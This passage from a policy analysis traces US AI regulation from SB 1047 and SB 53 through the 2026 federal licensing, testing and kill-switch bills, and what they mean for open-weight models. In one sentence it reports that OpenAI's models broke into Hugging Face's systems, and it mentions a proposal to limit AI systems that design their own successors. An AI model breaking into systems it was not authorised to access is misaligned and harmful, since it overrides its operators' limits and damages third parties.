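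Encode co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Wiener also backed both, so at least some of the advocates were the same. Bullock thinks the laws in California, New York and Illinois were always meant as a foundation for later efforts. If he is right, these advocates had mostly kept their views and changed their tactics.

The election of November 2024 is a weaker explanation for the state laws, because the veto, the expert group and the Ball and Kokotajlo proposal all came before it. Donald Trump's victory did make federal permits much less likely for a time, and he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. His victory may also have encouraged advocates to concentrate on the states, where bills could still pass.

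The threat of federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws, also doesn't explain the timing in California well. The Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025, and Wiener expanded SB 53 about a week later, when the threat had receded. Preemption better explains the changes in New York. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, shortly before Hochul approved an act that largely matched California's. When states have nearly identical rules, it is harder to complain that companies face conflicting ones.

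The leading laboratories also preferred transparency. Many of them already published safety policies and reports on their models, as Phillips-Robins and Singer note, so a law requiring these added little work. In 2025 Amodei urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish their risk plans before release, according to Biometric Update, and called a ten-year ban on state regulation "too blunt". Anthropic's support presumably made it easier for Newsom to sign SB 53. But companies that offer their models only through their own services gained nothing in particular from letting others publish weights, so their support is better evidence that the law was easy for them to follow than that it was fair to open developers.

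The backlash was therefore probably a major cause of the change in California, mostly through the veto, and an indirect cause in New York. But most of the backlash was not about open weights. By the end of August 2024, Wiener had removed the worst obstacle for open developers, and Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Closed-model companies shared the remaining objections to liability, audits and the general burden on the industry. There is little sign that the attacks on CAIP and Gladstone had much effect on these laws. CAIP, which had received more of that criticism than Wiener, still wanted permits in 2025.

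### Advocates who kept asking for approval

Others took a similar position to CAIP. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would bar developers from deploying the most capable models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. MIRI went further, calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

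These groups and politicians had less to lose by asking for too much. Wiener needed a legislature to pass his bill and a particular governor to sign it, but a research group that wants to change what people think is possible can keep the same demand for years. Much of the apparent softening among safety advocates came from those closest to passing a law.

### The return of approval in 2026

Transparency was the main goal for about a year and a half. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and officials who had dismissed such risks began to discuss licensing. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had previously asked mainly for disclosure. On June 10, two days before the administration used export controls against the company, he called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says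 government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Bullock described the use of export controls as the start of a de facto licensing regime. He objected that officials had improvised it using legal powers meant for other purposes, and had given the company no proper procedure to defend itself. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) made much the same complaint about the review process that followed in August. On this view, Congress is now choosing whether to put clear limits on a power that officials already use, rather than choosing between permits and freedom to release.

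At first, the bills in Congress still focused on transparency. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and, by the time they released a model, a report on its risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that these duties closely follow the state laws. Federally licensed private auditors would have checked the developers' precautions, but Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged them inadequate. An open developer could apparently have published its weights anyway. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

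Legislators soon proposed stronger measures. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require the companies to build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). SB 1047 had included a similar duty, which proved contentious. If the new duty covered copies on other people's computers, it would be a de facto ban on publishing weights. If it covered only copies the company controls, as in the final SB 1047, an open developer could comply, but the order would have little effect on a model already released.

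Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory safety testing the same month, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

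California changed course too. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the resulting recommendations, published on November 18, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). It could also limit AI systems that design their own successors. How legislators write the testing requirement would determine whether a model must pass before its weights can be published.

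Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised that he would act on the recommendations in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, was among those who welcomed the recommendations.

Wiener won Pelosi's old seat in Congress in November. He told MIT Technology Review that he supported a powerful federal regulator, compulsory tests and audits, and a kill switch (Newsroom America, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*, 2026). On December 3, Lotz reported that he wanted the next Congress to act (*Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, 2026). Wiener, who wrote SB 53, the best-known transparency law, thus went back to supporting stronger controls once they seemed politically possible. This supports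 the view that SB 53 was a tactical retreat, though he may instead have changed his mind twice, since the models of 2026 gave him new evidence of danger.

### Amodei's July essay and the replies

In a July 27 essay explaining why Anthropic had not signed Nvidia's letter, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wanted mandatory testing of capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He argued that these tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He cited research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training models in modules as one promising way to reduce it.

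Amodei did not explain in the essay what should happen to a model that fails, but he did in his June plan. According to The Decoder, qualified third parties would test models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency could block or withdraw those whose risks were unacceptable. The plan used aircraft inspections as the example. Together, the two texts would not ban open weights as a category, but they would let the government stop a particular open release. Amodei's statement is therefore accurate about general bans, but the developer of any sufficiently capable model would have to have it tested first, and the agency could refuse to let the release proceed.

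The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires a federal evaluation but does not let the evaluator block a release. The developer may also go ahead if the evaluation misses its deadline. A developer of open-weight models could therefore publish the weights after a delay, even if the results were bad. The rule would work like a transparency requirement with an outside examiner, though liability for severe harm could still discourage a release.

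Mike Masnick's reply in Techdirt (2026) mainly addresses Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation. He argues that tests would find a dangerous ability however the developer obtained it, so the crackdown would weaken cheaper competitors without improving safety. This is a good point about misuse, but Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States, and safety tests in America would not prevent that.

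Masnick is more moderate about testing. He calls it important and accepts that there are legitimate reasons to require it, but he fears that a legal mandate would become an expensive box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies could afford. He does not claim that tests alone would make open models impossible. Testing a model near the frontier would also probably cost much less than training it. The standard for passing matters much more to an open developer than the cost of the tests.

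*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes a position between the two. The firm thinks a threshold based on a model's abilities, with exemptions for smaller developers, is the right structure and would be easier to justify in law than a rule about openness. But it does not want AI laboratories to set the thresholds by themselves. It also says security professionals sometimes need open models for authorised work that closed services refuse to do, and proposes giving them different levels of access, with real accountability. That might help those professionals, but it would not help a developer who wants to give a model to everyone.

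Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. Until China agreed, an American test could delay the release of an American open model while a comparable Chinese model remained available.

### The federal bills in December 2026

In early December, members of Congress put forward two bills on frontier AI, and Trahan revised a third. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who welcomed all three, compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

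| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | Rule on release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff placed inside the companies | The model must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
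| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

The MONITOR Act has a full licensing system, so it fails the test for the models it covers, as CAIP's bills did. The SAFE AI Act has no licence in name, but a developer could not lawfully release a model that failed to meet the government's standards, and officials would examine the model before anyone outside the company used it. For an open developer, these rules are close to a permit requirement. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish weights unless the government blocked it.

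The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. Its July version had Republican sponsors. The requirements depended on the developer's size and included reports on models and plans for managing risk, according to Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). By December, Obernolte was no longer formally on the bill. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three proposals, but it includes a power that the June draft of the Great American AI Act seems to have lacked.

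A power to block releases affects open developers more than closed ones, even if the law treats them equally. A regulator that is unsure about a closed model can allow the release and intervene later. It can't do that with published weights, so a cautious official has good reason to block the open release and allow the closed one. The administration's own review process exempts American open models, and Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect putting that process into law. Whether Schiff's bill keeps the exemption would matter more to Meta or Amazon than almost anything else in it.

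The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Courts would then have to decide who is responsible when someone else modifies an open model and the modified copy causes damage. Wiener had tried to solve much the same problem with his $10 million threshold.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act was the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. In early December, an American developer could still publish weights under California's law without asking permission.
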